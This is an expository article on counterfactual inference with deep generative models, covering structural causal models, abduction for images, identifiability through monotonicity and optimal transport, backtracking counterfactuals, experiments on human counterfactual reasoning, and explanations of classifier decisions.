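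Interventions can still produce combinations that are rare or missing in the training data. The X-ray method pairs a diagnosis with a randomly chosen X-ray, so it may have to write a report for a clear chest X-ray and a diagnosis of pneumonia. If doctors rarely or never make that diagnosis from such an X-ray, the report network has to extrapolate, as CausalGAN does when it generates women with mustaches.

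### The order of computation and the order of causes

In any feed-forward network, fixing the value of a hidden unit can change only units in later layers, because the earlier ones have already been computed. The proof of this asymmetry for causal models also applies here, with units in place of variables and connections in place of arrows.

The proof also holds when the network's order is causally backwards. For example, a generator of weather scenes might first set the position of a barometer's needle and then draw a sky to match. Fixing the needle's unit at a low reading would make this generator draw storm clouds, although moving the needle on a real barometer doesn't change the weather. Likewise, the order in which any network produces its output, including the order of words in a language model, may not match the order of causes in the world.

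In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) studied interventions on hidden units in image generators that had no causal graph to follow. The generators build an image through layers, each with many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to positions in the image. Besserve and colleagues treat the channels as variables in a causal model whose equations are the network's own computations.

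Besserve and colleagues generate two faces and record the values of some channels during the generation of the second. They then generate the first face again with those values in place of the original ones, and measure how much each pixel changes. Averaging over many pairs of faces gives a map of the parts of the image that a channel influences. When they grouped the channels of a generator trained on CelebA by the similarity of their maps, they found three groups, one each for the background, the face and the hair. The grouping was stable, with more than 90 percent agreement between runs on different subsets of the channels, but it was much less stable with four groups.

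Replacing a whole group of channels transfers one feature from one image to another. A face can receive someone else's features but keep its own hair. In BigGAN, a larger generator trained on many kinds of objects, mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree. Besserve and colleagues had to intervene on two successive layers at once to get noticeable changes in the more complex generators.

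Some interventions push the network into states it would never reach on its own. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention "faithful" if the original generator could have produced every image that results from it. Setting one channel to a huge value may overload later layers and yield a meaningless picture, which is one reason they take values from real runs of the network. But faithfulness is judged only against the generator's own range of images. An unfaithful intervention may even be more useful if it shows an object in a setting that the training data never included.

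A clean transfer also doesn't show that two features are causally separate in the world. Suppose a generator has one group of channels for a lamp and another for the wall behind it. Switching the lamp on through its own channels might leave the wall dark, because the two groups are in the same layer and neither feeds into the other, whereas in a real room the lamp would light the wall. To predict that, the generator would need a connection from the lamp to the wall, and somebody would have to know to include it.

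## Generating the counterfactual of a particular example

Applying do(Y = 3) to a generative model normally produces new cases, each with freshly drawn noise. People often want to know about a particular case instead, such as how one patient's brain scan would look if that patient were ten years older. This requires an interventional counterfactual, which applies the intervention to an observed case and keeps that case's noise terms.

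Von Kügelgen and colleagues ask what would have happened in the running example if Y had been 3, given that we observed X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from the observation. The equations give U_X = 1, U_Y = 2 − 1 = 1 and U_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for Y by Y := 3.
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with the inferred noise. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

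Abduction lets us determine that Z is exactly 3 after do(Y = 3), rather than only that it has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Z matches the mean here by coincidence. If Z had been 5 in the observed case, U_Z would have been 2, and Z would have risen to 6.

Abduction doesn't always determine the noise completely. Suppose we had observed only that Y was 2. X would then have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and we would know nothing new about U_Z. If Y had been 3 in this case, the mean of X would still be 1 and the mean of Z would be 1 + 3 = 4. Both means lie between those we found earlier for setting Y to 3 and for observing Y to be 3.

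### Copying what the intervention can't reach

We knew X would still be 1 without calculating U_X. Abduction keeps the noise terms the same, so by the earlier proof we can copy every non-descendant of the target from the observation. U_Y has no effect after the intervention, so we needed only U_Z. In general, when we have observed every variable, we need to infer noise only for the target's descendants.

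In a learned model, copying is also more accurate than recomputing, because a network that infers a variable's noise and then regenerates the variable will usually get a slightly different value. But copying depends on a correct causal graph. If the graph is missing an arrow from Y to X, the procedure will copy X when X should have changed, and the output will still look normal.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Genotype, sex and age affect brain volume. Age and brain volume affect ventricle volume, and all five variables affect an MRI scan. To find out how the scan would look if the brain were smaller, we copy genotype, sex and age, recompute ventricle volume with its own noise term, and then redraw the scan. The scan is a descendant of every other variable, so we can never copy it. Abduction is also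 by far the hardest for the scan, because its noise has to account for the folds of the cortex, the slice position, the scanner and everything else that the five variables leave out.

### Deep structural causal models

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) shows how to perform all three steps with neural networks when one of the variables is an image. CausalGAN could already intervene on labels and generate matching faces, but it could not infer the noise behind a given photograph.

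In their models, each attribute that is a single number, such as age, has its own small normalizing flow, which takes the attribute's parents as an extra input. Running the flow backwards gives the exact noise term. A flow for the image would be expensive, since every intermediate step would have to hold as many numbers as the image has pixels. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder and split the image's noise into two parts. One is a short code z, which captures things like the style of a handwritten digit. The other, u, has one value per pixel and covers whatever the code misses. The decoder takes the code and the image's parents, pa, and predicts a mean μ for each pixel. The image is then

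x = μ(z, pa) + σu

where σ is the size of the pixel noise. For abduction, the encoder estimates z from the image and its parents, and the equation gives the rest of the noise, u = (x − μ(z, pa))/σ. For prediction, we keep z and u and put in the new values of the parents, pa*, which gives x* = μ(z, pa*) + σu. If σ is a constant, as in their experiments, substituting for u makes it cancel:

x* = x + μ(z, pa*) − μ(z, pa)

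The counterfactual image is the original plus the difference between two decoder outputs. For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 130, and the decoder predicts 120 with the old parents and 150 with the new ones. The counterfactual brightness is 130 + 150 − 120 = 160. The decoder's prediction for the original pixel was 10 too low, so the formula adds 10 to the new prediction.

The counterfactual keeps fine detail because that detail comes from the original image. An ordinary conditional generator would output only the mean, which is often blurry in simple autoencoders, or would add fresh random noise and make the picture grainy. The detail stays at its original pixel, so the formula suits changes in brightness better than changes that move things around. When the parents don't change, the formula returns an exact copy of the original image, however bad the decoder is, so a perfect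 copy can't be used to judge the model's quality.

### Thicker digits and older brains

Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using a set of tools called Morpho-MNIST that can measure and change the thickness of the strokes. They built a data set in which thickness t affects brightness i:

t := 0.5 + U_t,  i := 191 · s(0.5U_i + 2t − 5) + 64

Here s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A digit with a thickness of 2.5 and U_i = 0 has a brightness of about 160. If its thickness had been 3, its brightness would have been about 204. If someone had dimmed the digit instead, its thickness would have stayed at 2.5.

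Because the researchers wrote the equations themselves, they could calculate the true counterfactual images, which is almost never possible with real data. They compared three models. In the "independent" model, thickness and brightness affect neither each other nor the image. In the "conditional" model, both affect the image, but thickness doesn't affect brightness. The "full" model has the true graph. Each model had to generate an image of each digit as it would look with its thickness increased by 2. Errors are average differences per pixel. Fit is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, so a higher value is better.

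| Model | Error in reconstructing the original | Error in the counterfactual | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.50 | 41.6 | −5,925 |
| Conditional | 4.26 | 31.8 | −5,527 |
| Full | 4.43 | 17.6 | −5,693 |

The independent model leaves the image unchanged, so 41.6 is the error from making no edit. The conditional model thickens the strokes but keeps the old brightness. The full model changes both, and its error is less than half of 41.6.

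Neither of the other columns gives a reason to choose the full model. All three models reconstruct the originals about equally well, and the conditional model has the best overall fit even though its graph is wrong. The full model was better at predicting brightness from thickness, but this gain was tiny compared with the differences in how well the image networks happened to train.

A more realistic test used 13,750 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, reduced to 64-by-64-pixel slices. In the causal graph, sex and age affect brain volume, and age and brain volume affect the ventricles. Making a person older in the model enlarged the ventricles slightly and shrank the brain. Changing ventricle volume had a much more local effect, and changing sex had small effects across the whole image. The folds of the cortex stayed recognisable throughout.

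These results are plausible, but the evidence consists of example pictures, and nobody knows what the true counterfactuals look like. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that a second scan of the same person a few years later could roughly check the counterfactuals for age. They also stress that any conclusion depends on the graph. But the graph treats the two volumes as causes of the scans, even though they were measured from the scans.

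### Better codes

Later work has mostly kept the three steps and changed what abduction infers about the image. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single code with a hierarchy. The decoder builds the image through many layers, each with its own code, and the encoder infers these codes in the same order, from the top down. The decoder also predicts a separate σ for each pixel, so σ no longer cancels and the leftover detail scales with it.

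They compared the two designs on a version of the digit data that also allows interventions on the digit itself. Each test intervened on thickness, brightness or the digit, chosen at random. A classifier recognised the intended digit in 89.5 percent of the 2020 design's counterfactuals and 99.2 percent of the hierarchy's. The hierarchy also reduced the average brightness error from 9.6 to 2.2. Penalising the 2020 design's code more heavily in training raised its digit score to 98.3 percent, but also raised its brightness error to 15.6. The hierarchy also worked on brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels.

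A second version lets the codes depend on the attributes. The codes are then descendants of the attributes rather than noise, so they should change after an intervention, and abduction has to infer the noise behind each code. Letting the codes change made the counterfactuals match the requested digit slightly more often, but also made them more likely to lose the character of the original.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that a decoder's counterfactuals can fail to reflect the new attributes even if the images it generates from scratch match their attributes. They trained separate networks to predict the attributes from images, then fine-tuned the generator to make the values predicted from its counterfactuals match the requested ones. For interventions on brain volume, this reduced the average error from about 64 to 25 millilitres. They used the same networks to measure the error,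 though, so some of the improvement may come from the generator fitting those particular networks.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

Diffusion models produce sharper images than autoencoders, but they usually add new randomness at every step. A deterministic variant adds none after the start, so we can run it backwards from an image to the noise that would generate it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use this for what they call spatial abduction. They run the model backwards with the observed attributes as inputs to get a grid of noise the size of the image, then run it forwards from that noise with the new attributes.

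This kind of noise mainly encodes low-level structure, and the model gradually overwrites it while denoising, so a face can turn into someone else's. Semantic abduction also infers a short code for the image's high-level content and gives the model the same code at every denoising step.

Rasal and colleagues tested both on photographs of celebrities at 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows results for adding or removing eyeglasses. The eyeglasses score is the F1 score of a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Visual change compares the counterfactual with a reconstruction of the original, and lower values mean the images look more alike. Guidance is a common technique that exaggerates the influence of the attributes on the denoising.

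| Abduction | Guidance | Eyeglasses score | Visual change | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | No | 94.1 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Semantic | No | 93.3 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| Spatial | Yes | 99.1 | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| Semantic | Yes | 96.9 | 0.096 | 0.130 |

Without guidance, the semantic code cuts the reconstruction error to about a fifth and lowers the eyeglasses score by less than one point. Guidance makes the change to the eyeglasses more reliable but alters the rest of the face more. Rasal and colleagues reduce this side effect with a third method, dynamic abduction, which adjusts part of the guidance at every step to keep the generation close to the path that led back from the original image. They treat these adjustments as further noise terms to infer.

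In early experiments, making someone smile sometimes also removed their glasses or hair, though neither is an effect of smiling in the graph. The model can copy the label for eyeglasses and still draw a face without them, because the image network has to redraw every pixel and may have learned that smiles and glasses tend not to appear together. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the network four more attributes as inputs, including baldness and hats, and holding them fixed.

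Vishnubhatla and colleagues argue that much of this work confuses inversion, which finds an input from which a generator reproduces an image, with abduction, which infers the noise terms of a particular causal model. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) notes that abduction reduces to inversion when a variable's equation is invertible in its noise. But that requires the generator to be the image's equation in the causal model. Running a ready-made image generator backwards gives a grid of numbers that may help to preserve the picture but has no particular causal meaning.

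Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore investigate whether inversion is needed. Their alternative uses a generator that moves an image gradually between noise and data. At each stage, they compute the direction of movement under the old and new attributes, and shift the original image by the difference. If the attributes are the same, every difference is zero and the image does not change. This resembles the 2020 formula, which also adds the difference between two predictions to the original.

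### Two models with the same experiments

Better networks can't solve another problem, which is that the data may not determine the counterfactual. Suppose X and U are independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and consider two models for Y:

Y := X xor U  and  Y := U

"Xor" means that Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models, Y is 1 half the time whatever X is, so the observations are the same. Experiments also give the same results, because Y is still 1 half the time if we set X to either value, and X is still 1 half the time if we set Y.

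Suppose we observe X = 0 and Y = 0. Both models give U = 0. If X had been 1, Y would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. If X is a treatment and Y is recovery, the treatment in the first model reverses everyone's outcome, curing half the patients and harming the other half. In the second model it does nothing. Under either model, a trial of any size would find that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover.

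The two models do give the same values upstream of Y. If Y had been 1 in this case, X would still have been 0 in both. As long as the graph is right, the values of Y's non-descendants are certain, and only the downstream changes are in doubt.

The same thing happens with continuous variables. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compare three equations for an effect E of a cause C. C is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U is uniform between 0 and 1:

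- E := C + U
- E := C + 1 − U
- E := U if C is 0, and E := 2 − U if C is 1

In all three equations, E is uniform between 0 and 1 when C is 0, and uniform between 1 and 2 when C is 1. Suppose we observe C = 0 and E = 0.8 and ask what E would have been if C had been 1. The first two give 1.8, but the third gives 1.2.

The first two equations agree because they differ only in how they label the noise, so replacing U by 1 − U everywhere turns one into the other. To get from the first equation to the third, we have to replace U by 1 − U only when C is 1. Two invertible models that fit the same data give the same counterfactuals in every case if and only if a single relabelling of the noise, the same for all values of the causes, turns one into the other. The coin models also fail this condition, since we would have to swap the two values of U only when X is 1.

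### Keeping everyone's rank

When the effect is a single number, the usual way to get a unique counterfactual is to assume that its equation is strictly monotone in the noise, meaning that more noise either raises the effect for all values of the causes or lowers it for all of them. The third equation for E violates this assumption, because more noise raises E when C is 0 and lowers it when C is 1. This approach also requires a known graph and independent noise terms.

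Under these assumptions, a case keeps its percentile. The observed value of 0.8 is at the 80th percentile among cases with C = 0, so the counterfactual value is at the 80th percentile among cases with C = 1, which is 1.8. The running example works the same way. When X is 1 and Y is 2, Z has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the observed Z of 2 is one standard deviation below the mean. If Y had been 3, the mean would have been 4, so Z would have been 3, as we found.

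In the coin example, we can identify the right model if we make a related assumption, that the treatment never harms anyone. Half the patients recover with or without treatment, so it can't have cured anyone either, and the right model must be Y := U.

How reasonable this assumption is depends on the subject. It rules out a drug that helps some people and harms others, which real drugs sometimes do. An ordinary experiment can't test the assumption, because it shows how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment but not the same person's rank in both. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) looks for weaker conditions under which models with the same data would still give the same counterfactuals.

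### Images have no percentiles

An image consists of thousands of numbers, so there is no obvious way to rank images. An invertible equation is also not enough to determine the counterfactual. Suppose an effect consists of two numbers, and its noise is a pair of independent standard normal variables. In one model, the effect equals the noise whether C is 0 or 1. In another, it equals the noise when C is 0 and the noise rotated by a quarter turn when C is 1. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of this noise, so the two models fit the same data. But if we observe (1, 0) with C = 0, its counterfactual with C = 1 is (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second.

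A measured common cause can help here. Suppose it affects C and also shifts the noise, so that in one group of cases the cloud is centred to the right of the origin. A quarter turn would move that cloud above the origin, and the change would be detectable in the data. If the measured variable blocks all the back-door paths and changes the noise distribution in enough different ways, invertibility is sufficient.

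For images without such a variable, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues turned in 2025 to optimal transport, which here means moving one distribution onto another so that the average squared distance the points travel is as small as possible. In 1991 Yann Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one plan achieves this minimum. For single numbers, that plan keeps all the points in order, so it gives the percentile rule. For the round cloud, it moves nothing, which excludes the quarter turn. The dynamic version of the theory describes the plan as a continuous flow from noise to data, and generative models can learn such flows.

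Their theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the image's parents, has as many dimensions as the image, and is uniform on a cube. It also assumes that the images have a smooth enough distribution on a bounded, convex region. If the image's equation for each setting of the parents is the optimal transport map from the noise to the images, then the observed data determine every counterfactual. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the result as a version of monotonicity for many dimensions, but they note in an appendix that monotonicity in the ordinary geometric sense needs a further condition.

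The theorem determines which model to choose, but it can't show that the true mechanism is the optimal transport plan. If the true mechanism were the quarter turn, the method would return the wrong point with no sign of error. The choice of noise distribution can also change the counterfactuals in higher dimensions, though it makes no difference for single numbers.

Training usually approximates the optimal plan by pairing small batches of noise samples with small batches of images. If a batch mixes images with different attributes, the pairing tends to match each attribute to its own region of the noise. The noise then carries information about the attribute, which makes abduction go wrong. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by pairing only images that have the same attributes.

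One test of the method uses points on ellipses. Each point's cause is an angle, and its noise is the two numbers that fix the ellipse's shape. Computing where the point would have been at every other angle should trace out the whole ellipse. An earlier flow failed at this, with an average error of 607 percent. An ordinary modern flow had an error of 2.3 percent, and the version with optimal transport reduced this to 0.76 percent. The test favors the method because in the true equations each coordinate is a noise term multiplied by a positive number, so the true mechanism never rotates or reverses anything.

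The chest X-ray data had no true counterfactuals to compare against. The optimal-transport version did better than the ordinary flow for interventions on race but worse for interventions on disease. The researchers suggest that hidden common causes or a poor approximation of the optimal transport plan might explain this, and they warn that good scores on such images don't show that the counterfactuals are correct.

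Most other image models have no such guarantee. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that several different codes could explain the same photograph equally well and lead to different counterfactuals. Vishnubhatla and colleagues add that the optimal-transport condition must be imposed during training, so it can't be added later to a pretrained generator, however accurately the generator is inverted.

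## Counterfactuals that revise the causes

In the case with X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the interventional counterfactual made Y equal 3 by replacing Y's equation. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all three equations and instead changes the noise terms to values that would have made Y equal 3.

The observation gave U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. Since Y is X + U_Y, at least one of X and U_Y has to change. If U_Z stays at −1, three simple possibilities are:

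| What changes | X | U_Y | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Y's noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Only X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The first row matches the result of do(Y = 3). In the other two rows, X differs even though it is a cause of Y, and Z rises further because X also affects it directly. Any other values of X and U_Y that add up to 3 would also satisfy the equations, so we need some way to choose among them.

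### Which noise terms change

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose with what they call a backtracking conditional, written P_B(u* | u). If the actual noise terms were u, it gives the probability of each alternative setting u*. Suppose we observed z and want to know what would have happened if x* had been true. The probability of u* is then

P_B(u* | x*, z) ∝ Σ_u P(u) · P_B(u* | u)

where the sum covers every u that produces z, and any u* that doesn't produce x* gets probability zero. Solving the original equations with the remaining u* gives the counterfactual. In our case only one u produces the observation, so the sum has a single term.

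A natural choice for P_B is a normal distribution around each actual noise value, which makes small changes more probable than large ones. The most probable u* is then the one with the lowest cost

(u*_X − 1)²/σ_X² + (u*_Y − 1)²/σ_Y² + (u*_Z + 1)²/σ_Z²

where each σ² measures how readily that noise term changes. If all three equal 1, changing only X or only U_Y costs 1, while sharing the change costs 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A squared-distance cost therefore selects the last row of the table, with X = 1.5 and Z = 3.5.

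If the variances are unequal, let r = σ_X²/σ_Y². The best values are then X = 1 + r/(1 + r) and Z = 3 + r/(1 + r). These approach the interventional answer, X = 1 and Z = 3, when U_X varies much less than U_Y, and X = 2 and Z = 4 when it varies much more.

Other ways of measuring the change give other answers. If we add up the absolute sizes of the changes, every way of dividing the increase between X and U_Y gives a total of 1, so there is no single best answer. If we count how many noise terms change, the first two rows tie. Or we could ignore what actually happened and draw u* from the original noise distribution, which is the same as ordinary conditioning on Y = 3 and gives Z a mean of 4.5. Samples of X, Y and Z can't show which measure is right, so the modeller has to specify one.

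Some suppositions have no backtracking answer. For example, if the equation Y := X has no noise term, no setting of the noise makes X equal 1 and Y equal 2, though an intervention could. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest adding a switch for each equation, like Peña's variable F, so that one can weigh breaking an equation against changing the noise.

Backtracking also removes the asymmetry between causes and effects. Suppose X and Y always match a hidden coin toss U. The equations could be X := U and Y := X, or Y := U and X := Y, or X := U and Y := U. In all three models, if Y had been different, X would have been different too, but do(Y = y) can change X only in the second. More generally, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they compute the same values from the same noise, even if their arrows differ.

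### Breaking a law or changing the past

In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting conditions fix everything that happens. To imagine that something had gone differently, we have to change one or the other.

Pearl's firing squad example shows that the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on whether we intervene or revise the causes. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two riflemen shoot and kill the prisoner. Either shot would have been enough, and everyone always obeys. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene on that rifleman, perhaps by imagining that the rifle jammed, the second still shoots and the prisoner dies. If we instead keep everyone obedient, the first rifleman could have held fire only because the captain gave no signal, which means the court gave no order. The second rifleman then doesn't shoot either,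 and the prisoner lives.

Lewis asks us to imagine a "small miracle", a local violation of the laws just before the rifleman would have fired, and then let the laws run as usual. He preferred this to imagining a different past because of the argument about traces described earlier. But his account relies on judging which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and critics have found that notion too vague. Pearl also keeps the past and breaks a law, but he does it by deleting one equation, which is exact once we have a model.

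More recently, the philosophers Cian Dorr, Barry Loewer and Michael Esfeld have defended the opposite choice, that the laws would have held and the background conditions would have been slightly different. We then don't have to say that a law of nature would have failed if a rifleman had merely held fire. The drawback is that, if the world is deterministic, any difference in the present requires some difference at every earlier moment.

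Backtracking is a problem when we use counterfactuals to define causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes theories in which one event causes another, roughly, if the second would not have occurred without the first. Suppose a barometer had not fallen. If we backtrack, we infer that the air pressure would not have fallen either, so there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall then wrongly counts as a cause of the storm.

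Halpern and Pass nevertheless want a definition of causation that works with either kind of counterfactual. Roughly, they say that A caused B if there is some fact such that B would not have happened if A had not happened and that fact had still held. They apply this to a well-known puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if that had still been true without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have survived. The definition therefore counts Suzy's throw as a cause, but not Billy's.

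In Halpern and Pass's model, a single background variable determines who throws. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy had not thrown, so his throw also counts as a cause. We can rule this out by also holding the background variable at its actual value. Holding fixed only some of the causes of Billy's throw allows limited backtracking. Halpern and Pass consider this flexibility an advantage because their definition needs no extra rules for backtracking. Still, few people would say that Billy's throw broke the bottle, so someone looking for causes would usually want to exclude backtracking.

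Woodward holds that the two kinds of counterfactual answer different questions. He thinks we should intervene to find out whether C causes E, and backtrack to find out how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different, as when diagnosing a fault. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree, and this seems the best way to settle the dispute. In practice, though, an ordinary "what if" question often doesn't show which kind the speaker has in mind. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians backtrack, by looking for a likely change in circumstances that would have led to the event they are imagining. But a historian who knew that the first rifleman had nearly refused to shoot might find disobedience a smaller change than a different court order.

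### When people backtrack

Psychologists have tested which reading people adopt, mostly with imaginary machines structured like the firing squad. In these machines, component A makes B and C operate, and B and C make D operate. Participants learn that all four are operating, then judge whether A, C and D would have operated if B had not.

Under Pearl's approach, A and C would still have operated, and so would D if C alone is enough to run it. The main rival in this research is the philosopher Eric Hiddleston's minimal-network theory, which changes as little as possible without breaking any causal law. If A always makes B operate, the theory implies that A, C and D would all have been off.

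The early results conflicted. In 2005 Steven Sloman and David Lagnado found that 80 percent of participants thought D would still have occurred without B, and 79 percent thought A would still have occurred, as Pearl's approach predicts. In 2010 Lance Rips asked about devices with three or four components. *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* (Edwards and Rips, 2012) reports that the answers didn't strongly support either Pearl's theory or Hiddleston's, but were closer to Hiddleston's.

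Edwards and Rips suspected that people first explain to themselves why B was off. They gave 32 students questions about eight devices, telling some that a component "had not operated" and others that it "had failed". "Failed" suggests a fault inside the component, which is not evidence about its causes. Students who read "had not operated" gave backtracking explanations 65 percent of the time, versus 32 percent for those who read "had failed". Both groups were more willing to break a link that usually worked than one that always worked.

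Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, noticed another difference between the studies. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about D before A, whereas people who could choose their own order mostly started with A. In a first experiment, 40 participants chose their own order, and backtracking was common. For one device, which needed both B and C to run D, 24 people backtracked fully and 8 answered as Pearl's approach predicts.

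They then fixed the order for 320 new participants, each of whom saw one device. Some devices were running. Others were switched off, and for those the question was what would have happened if B had operated. The table shows, for each theory, how many people gave a full set of answers that fitted it.

| Order of questions | Fits Hiddleston (backtracking) | Fits Pearl (intervention) | Fits neither |
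|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then D | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| D, then C, then A | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Neither theory predicts that the order of the questions would affect the answers. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people reason about one part of the machine at a time. Someone who starts with D can answer that C would have kept it running, without thinking about A. Someone who starts with A has to decide immediately why B was off. About half the participants fitted neither theory, so the order of the questions leaves much unexplained.

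Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, tried to cover both kinds of answer with one model. Each noise term keeps its actual value with some probability, which they call stability, and is otherwise redrawn at random. In the model, people can treat the supposition as an intervention or an observation. One of their examples is a smoke alarm that went off while someone was cooking bacon. Suppose bacon is cooked on 90 percent of days and sets off the alarm 90 percent of the time, and nothing else sets it off. If someone had disabled the alarm, the bacon would still have been cooking. If we instead suppose only that the alarm was silent, and redraw all the noise, the probability of bacon falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 47 percent. Lucas and Kemp report that the model accounted well for six new experiments and four of Rips's. Von Kügelgen and colleagues,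 whose backtracking conditional includes this model as a special case, find it restrictive that a noise term must either keep its exact value or be redrawn independently of it.

Stability alone doesn't explain the effect of order. In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), Navarre, Quillien and colleagues added the assumption that people tend to treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined world. They fitted four models to data from the 320 participants and tested each on conditions left out of the fitting. Lower scores mean better predictions, and random guessing scores 83.2.

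| Model | Earlier answers carried forward | Earlier answers ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Intervention | 72.2 | 77.2 |

In the best model, people carry forward each earlier answer about two thirds of the time. Navarre and colleagues conclude that people may always backtrack, but often only as far as something unobserved, such as a soldier ignoring an order. Such backtracking would look just like an intervention, as in the first row of the table for X, Y and Z, so we can't tell directly from answers about A, C and D whether someone broke a law or changed a noise term.

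This is unlikely to be the final model. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment on a realistic situation with unreliable causal links. None of the models tested, including a new one, predicted the full range of people's judgments.

### Images with a different past

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply the idea to deep structural causal models like those of Pawlowski and colleagues. They run the networks backwards to infer the noise u behind an example, then look for new noise u* that solves

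minimise Σ_i w_i ‖u*_i − u_i‖², subject to F_S(u*) = x*_S

Here F is the function that computes all the variables from the noise, S is the set of variables whose values we suppose, and x*_S is those values. A large weight w_i heavily penalizes changes to the corresponding noise term. By default, all the weights are 1. Running the networks forwards on u* gives the counterfactual.

Since F is a neural network, the solution has no formula. The algorithm replaces F with a linear approximation around the current noise, solves the approximate problem with a heavy penalty for missing the supposed values, and repeats from the new point. A second version of the method draws random samples from the possible counterfactuals instead of finding only the most probable one.

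Kladny and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. If we intervene to make a digit brighter, its strokes stay thin, and the result can look unlike anything in the training data. With backtracking, the strokes also become thicker, because the smallest change to the noise terms that makes the digit brighter alters the noise for both thickness and brightness. If we suppose a different thickness instead, the two methods agree, because thickness has no causes in the model except its own noise, so backtracking has no earlier variable to change.

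For the same reason, the answer to a question about thickness shouldn't depend on the cost, but it did when the researchers trained a model with the arrow reversed. The two models for X and Y from earlier show why. In the original model, supposing Y = 3 gives an X anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on the weights. In the reversed model, Y's only cause is its own noise, so X := Y/2 + W_X gives 1.5 whatever the weights are. With equal variances the original model also gives 1.5, so a test with a single cost can miss that the graph is wrong.

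Kladny and colleagues also used photographs from CelebA with four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. For a photograph of an elderly woman, they asked what would have been different if she had had a beard. An intervention would add a beard to a woman's face, as CausalGAN did with mustaches. A version of their method that changes at most two noise terms instead turned the woman into a man of the same age, who was also balder because in the model being old and male makes baldness likely. A comparison method that ignored the causal graph and tried to change as few attributes as possible also changed the gender but left baldness unchanged.

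The method needs a known graph, no hidden common causes, and equations that can be run backwards. For images, Kladny and colleagues meet the last condition only approximately, by treating the decoder of an autoencoder as if it exactly reversed the encoder.

### Explaining a classifier's decision

Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what would have had to be different for it to be approved. The decision is an effect of the application, so intervening on the decision changes it to an approval but leaves the application the same. This doesn't answer the applicant's question. A useful answer has to identify changes to the causes, in this case the details of the application, that would have led to approval.

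Researchers have explained classifiers in a similar way since 2017, when Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for the input most similar to the original that would get a different decision. Kladny and colleagues show that these "counterfactual explanations" are a special case of their own method, with only two variables, the input and the classifier's output. The main difference is that their method measures similarity between noise terms instead of between inputs. In a model with more variables, this keeps the imagined input consistent with the causal relationships among its parts, whereas Wachter's method can raise an applicant's income and leave their savings unchanged, even if income affects savings.

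But an applicant who wants to know what to do next needs an intervention. If the bank advises them to earn $5,000 more, its prediction should include the effect of the extra income on their savings, but it shouldn't assume a different upbringing or an earlier career change that might have produced the income. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for people who want to understand or contest a decision, and accept that interventions are right for those planning to change the outcome.

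The method also depends on whether the question is about the classifier or the world. A disease affects how a chest X-ray looks, and the X-ray affects the classifier's diagnosis. To find out how the X-ray would look if the patient had been healthy, we remove the disease and follow the effects downstream. But if we want to know what would have made the classifier report a healthy patient, we have to work backwards from its output to the image, and the change we find may have nothing to do with the disease.

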